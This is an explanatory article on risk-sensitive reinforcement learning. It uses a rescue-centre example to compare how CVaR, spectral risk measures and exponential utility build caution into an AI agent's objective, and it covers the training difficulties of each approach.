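# Specifying risk attitudes in AI objectives through risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

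## What does it mean to value lives linearly and still avoid risk?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent observes the new state and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is the study of what "more" should mean when the same policy can, by chance, collect a lot of reward on one run and little on the next.

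The return is the total reward from one run of a task. (In long tasks, designers usually discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ to the power k, where γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.) The designer chooses a reward that represents the agent's goal, such as one point for every parcel a robot delivers or every person a rescue service saves. Because the environment is partly random, the same policy can produce different returns, each with some probability. The standard objective is the average of this probability distribution, called the expected return, and the agent learns to make it as high as it can.

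An average doesn't show how widely outcomes vary. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably returns 5 with one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses it, and would still choose it if the reliable policy returned 5.49. Such an agent is risk-neutral because it ranks options only by their average outcome, whereas a risk-averse agent would accept a lower average to reduce its exposure to bad outcomes.

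A risk-neutral agent is neutral about the quantity its reward measures. If it makes a single bet and its reward is the number of pounds it wins, it is neutral about pounds. If the designer instead sets the reward to the square root of that number, the agent is neutral about the square root and therefore cautious about pounds.

Much of the field has assumed that expected return is a sufficient objective. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and goals that include caution are obvious candidates for violating them. *R2L* (2025) argues for risk-sensitive control on the practical ground that maximising the mean can produce solutions that do well on average but are highly unreliable in use.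 Risk-sensitive control replaces the mean with a risk measure, which is another way of summarising the whole distribution of returns as one number.

### The rescue centre

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma (2022) describes an artificial rescue coordination centre that can send a team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will save one person for certain. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The two options don't differ in any other morally important way.

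Take the return to be the number of lives saved. Thoma finds it plausible that the centre's objective should be linear in that number, with each additional life saved worth the same as the one before it, since all lives are equally valuable. The gamble then saves 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 lives on average and the sure rescue saves 1, so a risk-neutral centre always goes to Accident 2. Thoma thinks that many people, given time to deliberate, would go to Accident 1, and that their choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

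For readers who do not share that reaction, Thoma lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. The gamble still saves 1.02 lives on average, so a risk-neutral centre must still take it. The centre would accept a 66% chance of everyone dying in order to raise the average by 0.02 lives. It is hard to see what would be wrong with saving the one person instead.

Thoma predicts what people would choose here, but no survey backs the prediction. The nearest experiment is an old one by Tversky and Kahneman, which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) recounts. An epidemic threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Both save 200 people on average, and 72% of subjects chose the sure programme. But when the experimenters described the same two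 programmes by the number who would die, 78% chose the gamble. So caution about lives is common, but a change of wording can reverse it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a degree of caution directly from people's choices. It is less of a problem for Thoma, whose claim is about what people may reasonably choose after reflection.

Someone who takes £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300 gives up £50 on average. They may do so because the first hundred pounds matters more to them than the second or third, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. This cannot explain caution about lives when they are valued linearly, because the third person's life is worth exactly as much as the first's. Someone who values lives this way and still avoids risk shows what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion, which is caution that diminishing marginal utility cannot explain.

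Standard AI design does not let a system value lives linearly and still avoid risk. Designers write an objective function that measures how well the system meets its goals, then program or train the system to maximise the function's expected value. Thoma points to Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which defines a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to maximise its performance measure. If the measure is lives saved, such an agent takes the 34% gamble. This attitude to risk comes from the standard method, and few designers seem to have chosen it on purpose.

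### Putting a number on caution

A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed outcome that an agent ranks equal to a given gamble. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) describes it as the sure amount an agent would accept instead of taking the risk. The certainty equivalent of Accident 2 is the average, 1.5 lives, for a risk-neutral centre, but it must be below 1 for anyone who prefers Accident 1. The difference between the average and the certainty equivalent is how much the agent will give up to avoid the uncertainty, which is more than half a life for an agent who prefers Accident 1.

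When an agent scores each outcome x with a utility function u and maximises the average score, the certainty equivalent is u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), the average score converted back into the original units. If u is the square root, Accident 2 has an average score of 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, and squaring that gives a certainty equivalent of 0.75 lives. The sure rescue at Accident 1 has a certainty equivalent of 1 life, so the agent goes there. In the 34% variant, the certainty equivalent of Accident 2 drops to about 0.35 lives.

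### Three places where caution can enter

Most objectives for a choice like this one fit a single template:

score = sum over outcomes of (weight) × u(v(x))

Here v(x) is the value of outcome x, u is a utility function applied to that value, and the weight reflects how probable the outcome is. The standard objective sets v(x) to the number of lives, makes u linear, and uses the outcomes' probabilities as the weights. A designer can build in caution by changing any of these three.

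One way to make the objective avoid risk is to change the value v it gives to outcomes. Let v be the square root of the number of lives saved, so that one life is worth 1, two are worth 1.41 and three are worth 1.73. The centre then goes to Accident 1, but only because it no longer values lives linearly. The square root also distorts choices that involve no uncertainty. Suppose the objective subtracts half a point for sending a helicopter, which is certain to raise the number saved from two to three. At one point per life, the flight is worth it. Under the square root, the third life adds only 0.32, so the centre doesn't send the helicopter.

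Scope insensitivity, which means caring hardly more about 1,000 deaths than about 100, is an example of this kind of distorted value and can appear without any gamble. Slovic (2024) reports in *Valuing life* that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute must save to merit a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, but 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Caution under uncertainty is about how a person ranks gambles, and a very cautious person can still hold that 1,000 deaths are exactly ten times as bad as 100.

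Another approach keeps v linear and applies a curved utility u, such as the square root, to it. Skalse and Abate explain that if an agent maximises the average of a concave function of some utility (one that rises ever more slowly), it will be risk-averse about the original utility. The rescue centre again goes to Accident 1, but this time the helicopter flies, because the centre compares u(3 − 0.5) with u(2), and any rising curve puts 2.5 above 2. The curve leaves the linear ranking of certain outcomes unchanged and matters only when there is a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that philosophers disagree over whether utility measures a real quantity such as goodness or merely represents a person's preferences, so it is contested whether u is really distinct from v.

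**The weight on probabilities.** The third option keeps both v and u linear. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory, the orthodox theory on which rational agents maximise average utility, overlooks part of what it is to pursue one's ends rationally. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of its probability. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, the probability is squared. For Accident 2, the worst outcome is 0 lives and there is a 50% chance of doing better by 3, so the gamble is worth 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 lives. The agent still believes that the chance is 50%, but it gives the better outcome less weight than expected utility theory would.

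The square-root curve also gave 0.75. The two mechanisms give exactly the same value for any gamble between saving some number of people and saving nobody, so watching an agent make such choices would not show which one it uses. They give different values when somebody is safe whatever happens. If one guaranteed rescue is added to both outcomes of Accident 2, the team saves either one person or four, an average of 2.5. The curved utility then gives a certainty equivalent of 2.25, and the squared probabilities give 1.75. A designer therefore has to choose which mechanism to use as well as how cautious to make the agent.

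One reason to take the third form seriously is that some common preferences don't fit any utility curve. In a problem that Maurice Allais posed in 1953, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so an agent that maximizes average utility must choose the same way in both, whatever the shape of its utility curve. An agent that also weights probabilities can make both of the common choices. This is evidence about how people choose, and a defender of expected utility can reply that they are making a mistake.

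Two standard techniques in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning fit the template directly. Exponential utility uses a particular curve for u, and conditional value-at-risk sets the weights so that only the worst fraction of outcomes is averaged.

### Why changing the reward is not enough

For a single decision, caution can be written into the reward without changing the learning method, by making the reward the square root of the number of people the centre saves. This doesn't work over a series of decisions, because the agent adds up its rewards. Two rescues of one person each would earn √1 + √1 = 2, but the square root of the total saved is √2 ≈ 1.41.

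Skalse and Abate prove that changing the reward function cannot, in general, capture risk aversion. If γ is at least 0.5 and a new reward function puts every conceivable run of the task in the same order as the old one, then the new return must equal the old return multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. It therefore cannot be a curved function of the old return, as risk aversion would require. Intuitively, a cautious agent's willingness to gamble may depend on how much it has already collected, whereas an agent that maximises expected return always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

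The theorem covers all conceivable sequences of states and actions, but there are exceptions in particular environments, such as those where paths branch and never rejoin. A designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to exploit such an exception, and the resulting reward would stop working in a different one. In most cases, then, the designer has to build caution into the objective itself.

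Every such objective contains a number that somebody has to pick, and the squaring above was an arbitrary choice. With a general exponent k in its place, the 50% gamble is worth 3 × 0.5ᵏ lives, which falls below 1 once k passes about 1.58. In the 34% variant the threshold is about 1.02, so almost any caution is enough to favour the sure rescue. Two people with exponents of 1.3 and 2 would both choose the sure rescue at 34%, but at 50% the first would take the gamble and the second would not, even if they agreed on all the probabilities and that every life counts equally.

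This raises two questions for designers of such a system. Can one objective combine linear valuation with caution, or does adding a curve or a set of weights make lives count unequally in another way? If it can, who should set the degree of caution when the system acts for people who would choose different levels?

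## How does conditional value-at-risk make an agent cautious?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) makes an agent cautious only by changing how much weight each outcome gets, and the value of outcomes stays linear. The designer picks a level α between 0 and 1, and the agent ranks policies by the average of the worst fraction α of their returns. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, so the agent is risk-neutral. At α = 0.05 the agent compares policies only by their worst 5% of runs. The measure comes from finance, where people usually apply it to losses, so the bad tail is the upper one. Some papers write 95% for what is α = 0.05 here.

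### Averaging the tail

Conditional value-at-risk builds on a simpler quantity, value-at-risk (VaR). The VaR at level α is the smallest number z such that the return is at most z with probability at least α. If a robot delivers 40 parcels or fewer on exactly 5% of days, its VaR at α = 0.05 is 40 parcels.

VaR makes a poor objective by itself because it ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. The robot's VaR is 40 whether it delivers 39 parcels on its worst days or none. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, also point out that a small error in the estimated probabilities can change a quantile a great deal. For example, Thoma's Accident 2 has an even chance of saving three people or nobody, so its VaR at α = 0.5 is 0. If the chance of failure falls from 50% to 49%, the VaR rises to 3.

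CVaR smooths this out by averaging the VaR over every level from 0 up to α:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du

When the chance of failure falls to 49%, the CVaR at α = 0.5 rises only from 0 to 0.06.

Many papers define CVaR as the average return among runs at or below the VaR. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, give both definitions and restrict this one to continuous returns. The restriction matters for the rescue centre because its returns are discrete. At α = 0.6, the VaR of Accident 2 is 3 lives. Every outcome is at or below 3, so this definition averages them all and gives 1.5 lives, the risk-neutral answer. But the worst 60% of outcomes consists of the 50% in which nobody survives and another 10% in which three people do, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 3)/0.6 = 0.5 lives.

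A second formula for CVaR does most of the work in reinforcement learning. It goes back to 2000, when Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to calculate VaR and optimise CVaR at the same time:

CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[(η − X)⁺] }

The term (η − X)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below a target η, or zero if it doesn't. Raising the target by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and increases the penalty by that amount times the probability of missing the target, divided by α. Raising η therefore increases the formula's value until the probability of a miss reaches α. The η at that point is the VaR, and the formula's maximum value is the CVaR.

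Once η is fixed, the rest of the formula is an average, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses this by running a standard learning algorithm inside a search for η. However, it applies the formula to the rewards of single steps, and guarding against low rewards at single steps is different from guarding against a low total. The rest of this section is about total reward.

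### The rescue choice

The sure rescue at Accident 1 has a CVaR of 1 life at every α, because its worst outcomes are the same as its best. For Accident 2, the worst half of the outcomes are all zero, so the CVaR is 0 for any α up to 0.5. Above that, successful rescues start to enter the average:

CVaR_α(Accident 2) = 3(α − 0.5)/α

This is 0.5 lives at α = 0.6 and 1.5 lives at α = 1. It equals 1 at α = 0.75, so the centre chooses the sure rescue below that threshold and the gamble above it. In Thoma's 34% variant, the threshold rises to 0.99.

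The thresholds are far from the levels researchers normally use. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.05. A rescue centre with α = 0.05 would choose to save one person for certain over a 94% chance of saving three, because the 6% chance of failure covers all of the worst 5% of outcomes. Few people who prefer Accident 1 would be that cautious. A level that seems sensible for keeping a robot out of a ditch may be far too cautious for choosing between rescues.

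### What CVaR leaves out

At α = 0.5 or below, Accident 2 scores 0 whether the team could save three people or three million, so the centre would rather save one person for certain than take an even chance of saving three million. It would also be indifferent between sending the team to Accident 2 and keeping it at the base, because both score 0.

Caution alone doesn't cause this. The square-root utility and the squared probabilities from the previous section, which both valued Accident 2 at 0.75 lives, value the three-million version at 750,000 lives. CVaR differs because its weights drop to exactly zero at α. Near that drop, a small change in α can change a gamble's value greatly. The three-million gamble is worth about 58,800 lives at α = 0.51 and nothing at α = 0.50.

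The zero weight is defensible if an objective is meant to guarantee a minimum, because outcomes far above that minimum are then irrelevant. A bridge designer, for example, gives no credit for extra strength on calm days. But a rescue centre has no natural minimum, and a score that doesn't change when 2,999,997 more people could live is hard to reconcile with valuing lives linearly.

### An adversary with a budget

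CVaR looks less arbitrary under an equivalent definition, as the lowest average that an adversary can bring about by changing the probabilities before the agent acts. The adversary may not multiply the probability of any outcome by more than 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. At α = 0.75, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 4/3. It does the most harm by raising the chance of failure at Accident 2 from 1/2 to 2/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance of saving three people and an average of 1 life saved, the same as the sure rescue. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double the chance of failure and make it certain, so the number of people the risky rescue could save no longer matters.

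*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves the equivalence for tasks with many steps. In these tasks, the adversary changes the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the product of its changes along the way is limited. With α = 0.1 the limit is a factor of 10, so an adversary that makes one bad event five times as likely can at most double the probability of a later one.

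The equivalence gives α a second meaning. A designer might be neutral about risk to lives but suspect that the true chance of failure is up to a third higher than the estimate. Guarding against that error also leads to α = 0.75. The centre would make the same choices whether α reflected caution about lives or distrust of the estimates, but better data would reduce only the distrust.

The adversary never lets the agent reach some states because they occur only on very fortunate paths, and CVaR barely constrains how the agent acts there. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) finds that an earlier algorithm prepares for the worst possible case in these states, which is needlessly conservative. It proposes maximising the average return there instead, as long as the overall CVaR stays at its best value. Under the same rule, the rescue team would leave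 the base when Accident 2 is the only call, because going and staying have the same CVaR and going has the higher average. The rule would not help when the choice is between one sure rescue and an even chance of saving three million, because the first has a CVaR of 1 and the second has a CVaR of 0.

### Training on the worst episodes

The most common way to train for CVaR is a policy gradient. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, and the algorithm repeatedly moves the parameters a little in the direction that raises the objective. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) derived the version for CVaR and tested it on the game Tetris. Each round of training has four steps:

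1. The agent runs N episodes (complete runs of the task) with its current policy.
2. The algorithm ranks the episodes by return R and finds the return q at the α-quantile.
3. It keeps the episodes with returns at or below q and discards the others.
4. For each episode it keeps, it multiplies R − q by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. It adds up the results, divides by αN and moves the parameters in that direction.

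Since R − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, most strongly in the worst ones. The actions in good episodes become more likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

Optimizing CVaR wastes data. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the algorithm learns from the worst 50 and discards the other 950. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the tail fraction times the number of episodes the effective sample size. A batch of 20 episodes at α = 0.1 leaves only two to learn from, and a batch may contain no examples of extremely rare disasters. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this by fitting a statistical model to the losses beyond a threshold and estimating the CVaR from that model. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that moderately bad losses show how the extreme ones are distributed.

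Discarding good episodes also causes a problem that more data can't fix. As Mead and colleagues note, an episode may have a high return because the agent was lucky or because it did something clever. The algorithm discards it in either case, which Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". This problem is separate from the zero weight that CVaR gives to good outcomes. It matters even to someone who cares only about the tail, because an agent might need to copy its best episodes to improve its worst ones.

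Greenberg and colleagues give the example of a maze with a guard. The agent gets 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, 32 on average. A longer path avoids the zone. The short path has a better average score than the long path but a worse CVaR at α = 0.05. When they trained an agent with the standard method, it took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes were ever among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them, and the agent did not settle on the long path.

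In most rounds the worst 5% of episodes also had identical returns. The agent had wandered about without meeting the guard or finding the target, and had lost exactly 32 points each time. R − q was then zero in every episode that the algorithm kept, so the gradient was zero too. Greenberg and colleagues prove that an agent in this state is unlikely to escape it by chance. If the worst 25% of returns are all equal, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 episodes, the probability of escaping within a million rounds is below one in ten million. The rescue centre could have the same problem. As long as its policy saves nobody in well over 5% of missions, an algorithm with α = 0.05 keeps only missions with a return of zero and has nothing to learn from.

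### Learning from the other 95%

Greenberg and colleagues' own remedy changes training in two ways. Training starts at α = 1 and gradually lowers the level, reaching the target after 80% of the rounds, so that the agent learns from its successes early on. A sampler also selects difficult conditions, such as mazes with the guard present, more often than they would naturally occur, and the algorithm reweights the episodes to correct for this. With 250 rounds of 400 episodes each, the agent learned to take the long path. Both changes were necessary. With only the gradual schedule, the agent took the short path, and with only the sampler, it still failed to learn from its successes.

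They also trained agents to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds without crashing, at α = 0.01. At each of its decisions, the lead car had a 0.002 probability of braking hard. The new method cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines, while the standard CVaR method did worse, even on CVaR, than an agent trained to maximise average return. The sampler needs control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but much harder when the data are records of real emergencies. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to stop a process, still uses a gradual schedule, combined with a soft penalty at each time step.

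Return capping, from Mead and colleagues, needs no such control. It keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap C as C. The formula with η justifies this. For a fixed η, η minus the shortfall is the smaller of R and η, so maximising the formula over policies is equivalent to maximising the average of min(R, η). Mead and colleagues prove that if C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR. Any return beyond the cap is still ignored, but a good episode now counts as better than a bad one, so the agent can learn from the difference.

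Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches and stops it from falling below a floor. Mead and colleagues ran each method with six random seeds on a version of the guarded maze at α = 0.05. All six agents trained with return capping found the cautious path. None of the agents trained with the standard CVaR gradient reached the target. A stronger baseline, which applied the PPO algorithm to the worst episodes, found the cautious path twice, the short path once and no path to the target three times.

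Their betting game shows a different failure. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximises the average return but loses everything about 74% of the time. At α = 0.2, training with the standard CVaR gradient produced an agent that bet nothing, although the odds were good enough for a cautious player to gain by betting something. Return capping did better. Failed training can therefore make an agent more timid than its objective requires, and someone who saw only its behaviour might wrongly blame the choice of α.

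Later results for return capping are more mixed. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, tested it in a similar maze with α = 0.1, ten seeds and 20 episodes per update. Return capping learned policies with high returns but did not reach the cautious path on every seed. Their own method did, using a second gradient that is based on the quantiles of the return and draws on all the data. The cap may explain part of the disagreement. Luo and Delage had the theoretically correct value available for their maze, but Mead and colleagues had already found that starting from this value worked badly in mazes, because a high cap led the agent to the short path before it had explored the long one. Each group also tuned and tested its own method, on toy problems with an obvious cautious solution. The experiments establish that the standard gradient often fails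 and that using all the episodes helps, but they don't settle which remedy is best.

Reward redistribution addresses the same problem without policy gradients. In an older approach, Bäuerle and Ott (2011) add the running total of rewards to the state and give the agent a single reward at the end, equal to minus its shortfall from η, so the agent may act for a long time without feedback. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) instead reward the agent at each step by the amount that step reduces the shortfall. If η is 3 lives, each of the first three rescues earns one point and a fourth earns nothing. Without discounting, return capping uses the same step-by-step reward, but Muni and colleagues solve for a whole grid of targets at once, so one training run yields a policy for every α. They also prove that their algorithms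 converge.

They tested this on a small grid in which a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. With ten seeds, 10,000 test runs per policy and α between 0.01 and 1, the robot entered fewer craters as α fell. At small α it beat the risk-neutral policy on CVaR. At around α = 0.5 to 0.6 it switched to a longer and safer route. The learning version converged within 50,000 iterations. So far the method works with tables that store a value for every state, which limits it to small problems. But for anyone who has to choose α, it is a real advantage to see the behaviour at every level before committing to one. (The running total in the state also hints at a difficulty with CVaR, which is that what the agent wants can change partway through a task.)

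### Restoring weight to good outcomes

All these remedies help an agent maximise CVaR. But an agent that maximises it perfectly at α = 0.5 still prefers saving one person for certain to an even chance of saving three million, and changing that preference requires a different objective.

The simplest is a mixture of the mean and CVaR, with a weight ω on the mean:

score = ω × mean + (1 − ω) × CVaR_α

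At α = 0.5, Accident 2 scores 1.5ω, so the centre takes the gamble only if ω is above 2/3. With three million lives at stake, the gamble scores 1,500,000ω, so the centre prefers it by a wide margin even at ω = 0.001. Another option is to maximise the average subject to a floor on CVaR. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) worked out this method for investment portfolios in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*. But if the centre must keep its CVaR at α = 0.5 at 1 life or more, it must still reject the three-million gamble, however large the prize.

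Spectral risk measures generalise the mixture. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, adopt them partly because CVaR disregards potential upsides. A spectral measure is a weighted average of the outcomes, ordered from worst to best, with weight φ(u) at each position u between 0 and 1. The weights can't be negative, can't increase from worse outcomes to better ones, and must average 1. For CVaR, φ(u) is 1/α up to u = α and 0 afterwards, while for the mean it is 1 throughout.

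Moghimi and Ku's list of spectra includes dual power, which has the weight k(1 − u)^(k−1). At k = 2, the weight falls in a straight line from 2 at the worst outcome to 0 at the best. This is the same rule as squaring the probabilities in Buchak's theory, so Accident 2 is again worth 0.75 lives.

Any spectral measure is also a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels. A worked example in *Beyond CVaR* (2025) puts 70% of the weight on α = 0.4 and 30% on α = 0.8. Under this mixture, Accident 2 is worth about 0.34 lives and the three-million version about 337,500. But the best 20% of outcomes still have no weight, so a 10% chance of saving three million, with nobody saved otherwise, scores 0. Only a mixture that extends to α = 1 gives weight to every outcome.

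A designer who adds the mean to CVaR to fix its blind spot also accepts some extremely long odds, and would need to choose a different curve to avoid them. Suppose a centre can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 million people, which saves 100 on average. Under a mean-CVaR objective with ω = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the centre values the long shot at 10 lives and leaves the one person to die. Under the dual power spectrum with k = 2, it values the long shot at a ten-thousandth of a life and saves the one person. Both objectives prefer an even chance of saving three million people to saving one person for certain.

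## How does exponential utility make an agent cautious?

Exponential utility puts all the caution into the curve u. The agent scores a return x as

u(x) = −e^(−βx)

and maximises the average score. Each additional unit of return raises the score by less than the one before, and a larger β makes these gains shrink faster. (Some papers use the opposite sign, so that a negative β means caution.)

Converting the average score back into units of return gives the certainty equivalent, also known as the entropic risk measure:

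CE_β(X) = −(1/β) × ln E[e^(−βX)]

Bad outcomes dominate the average inside the logarithm. At β = 1, a mission that saves nobody contributes 1 to that average, while a mission that saves three people contributes 0.05.

### From the average to the worst case

For small β, e^(−βX) is close to 1 − βX + β²X²/2. Averaging this and taking the logarithm gives

CE_β(X) ≈ E[X] − (β/2) × Var(X)

so a mildly cautious agent subtracts half of β times the variance from the mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, point out that the exact formula is easier to work with than the variance.

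As β approaches 0, the penalty vanishes and the agent becomes risk-neutral. As β grows, the term for the worst outcome dominates the others, and the certainty equivalent falls towards that outcome, however unlikely it is.

In Accident 2, where the mission has an even chance of saving three people or nobody, the approximation is accurate when β is small but not when it is large. At β = 0.1, the exact and approximate values are both 1.39 lives. At β = 2, the exact value is 0.35 lives, but the approximation gives −0.75, which is impossible because the mission can't save fewer than zero people.

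The centre is indifferent between the two accidents when (1 + e^(−3β))/2 = e^(−β). Apart from β = 0, the only solution is β ≈ 0.481, so the centre chooses the sure rescue when β is above that value. In the variant with a 34% chance of success, the threshold drops to about 0.02.

If the team has already saved c people, each term e^(−β(c + X)) equals e^(−βc) × e^(−βX). The factor e^(−βc) comes out of the average, so the certainty equivalent rises by exactly c. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and some researchers propose training it into language models. Adding one guaranteed rescue to both outcomes of Accident 2 raises the certainty equivalent at β = 0.481 from 1 life to 2. Under square-root utility, the same addition raised it from 0.75 to 2.25, because a square-root agent becomes less cautious as its total grows.

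### β has units

The exponent βx has to be a pure number, so β has a unit, and the threshold is 0.481 per life. If a designer starts counting lives in thousands but leaves β at 0.481, β is equivalent to only 0.000481 per life, and the centre goes to Accident 2. To keep the same risk attitude, the designer would have to raise β to 481.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that changing the currency changes the entropic risk measure, which is awkward in finance. They think this matters less in reinforcement learning because designers usually rescale rewards to a standard range. But rescaling also changes what the risk parameter β means, so a value copied from one task to another can express a very different degree of caution.

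Caution also depends on the size of the stakes. At β = 0.481, a centre that is indifferent between one sure life and an even chance of three firmly prefers 10 sure lives to an even chance of 30. As the number of people at Accident 2 grows, the value of the gamble approaches a limit of ln 2/β, or 1.44 lives, so the centre would rather save two people for certain than take an even chance of saving three million. Above β = 0.693, it would prefer even one certain life to that gamble. Exponential utility therefore ignores the large possible gain almost as completely as CVaR at α = 0.5, which valued the gamble at zero. With a much smaller β, such as 0.481 per million lives, the centre would value the large gamble at a million lives but would be almost exactly risk-neutral at Accident 2.

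### An adversary who pays for each change

Like CVaR, exponential utility is equivalent to guarding against an adversary. This one can change the probabilities in any way but has to pay for it:

CE_β(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/β) × D(Q, P) }

P stands for the agent's probabilities and Q for the adversary's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(Q/P), which is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as they differ more. A large β makes the adversary's penalty for changing the probabilities small.

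At β = 0.481, the adversary does best by raising the chance of failure at Accident 2 from 50% to 81%. The average falls to 0.57 lives, and the penalty for the change adds 0.43, for a total of 1. The adversary could also make failure certain for a penalty of 1.44 lives, so the gamble can never be worth more than 1.44 lives, however many people are at the site.

So β, like α, can also represent distrust of the agent's model. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe Luo and Young's (2010) model of household saving, in which data on consumption and savings can't distinguish risk sensitivity from robustness to a wrong model.

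Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, favour a variant called entropic value-at-risk, partly because β is hard to interpret. This variant caps the adversary's divergence at −ln α instead of penalising it. The designer picks a level α between 0 and 1, as with CVaR, and the units no longer matter. The centre chooses the sure rescue when α is below about 0.945. But at α = 0.5 the cap is just high enough for the adversary to make failure certain, so the three-million gamble scores zero again.

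### Planning backwards

A task with many steps has too many possible plans to compare one by one. Standard reinforcement learning avoids this comparison by using the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of the immediate reward and the average value of the next state. A planner can solve the equation by working backwards from the last step.

Exponential utility has its own version, because the exponential of a sum is a product: e^(−β(r + rest)) = e^(−βr) × e^(−β × rest). Let W(s) be the lowest average of e^(−β × future reward) that the agent can achieve from state s. Then

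W(s) = min over actions of E[e^(−βr) × W(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and W is 1 when the task is over. This multiplicative Bellman equation goes back to Howard and Matheson (1972), whose paper, according to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, gave risk-sensitive decision processes their name.

Suppose β is 0.5 and a team saves two people today. Tomorrow the road will be clear or blocked, with equal probability. If it is blocked, the team can do nothing, so W = 1. If it is clear, the team can choose between the sure rescue at Accident 1, which gives 0.607, and the gamble at Accident 2, which gives 0.612. Lower is better, so the team will go to Accident 1. For today, W = 0.368 × (0.5 × 0.607 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.296. The certainty equivalent is therefore 2.44 lives, compared with an average of 2.5.

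The planner made tomorrow's choice without using today's total, because having already saved two people multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same factor. An agent that maximises CVaR, however, needs the running total to calculate how far it is from its target.

Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, illustrates the difference with a journey. It takes, say, 10 minutes in normal traffic, which has a 90% chance, and 20 to 80 minutes in busy traffic. The CVaR, taken here as the average of the worst half of journeys, is 18 minutes. Calculating the CVaR for each traffic condition first, and then the CVaR of those two figures, gives 21 minutes. The entropic measure gives the same result whether it is calculated in one step or two.

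According to Marthe and colleagues, exponential utility is the only non-linear measure of the total return that allows backward planning on the state alone. They also prove that the best policy changes at only a finite number of values of β, and give an algorithm for finding all of these policies. A designer can therefore examine every one of them before choosing β.

### What discounting does

All of this assumes that rewards count equally whenever they arrive. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, which has the same effect on the agent's attitude to risk as reducing β to βγ^k. The agent therefore plans to be less cautious in the future than it is now.

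A centre with β = 0.6 per life and γ = 0.99 per day chooses the sure rescue if the two accidents happen today. If the same choice is 22 or more days away, the effective coefficient is below 0.481, so the centre plans to gamble. When the day comes, it recalculates with β = 0.6 and chooses the sure rescue, so its plans are not time-consistent.

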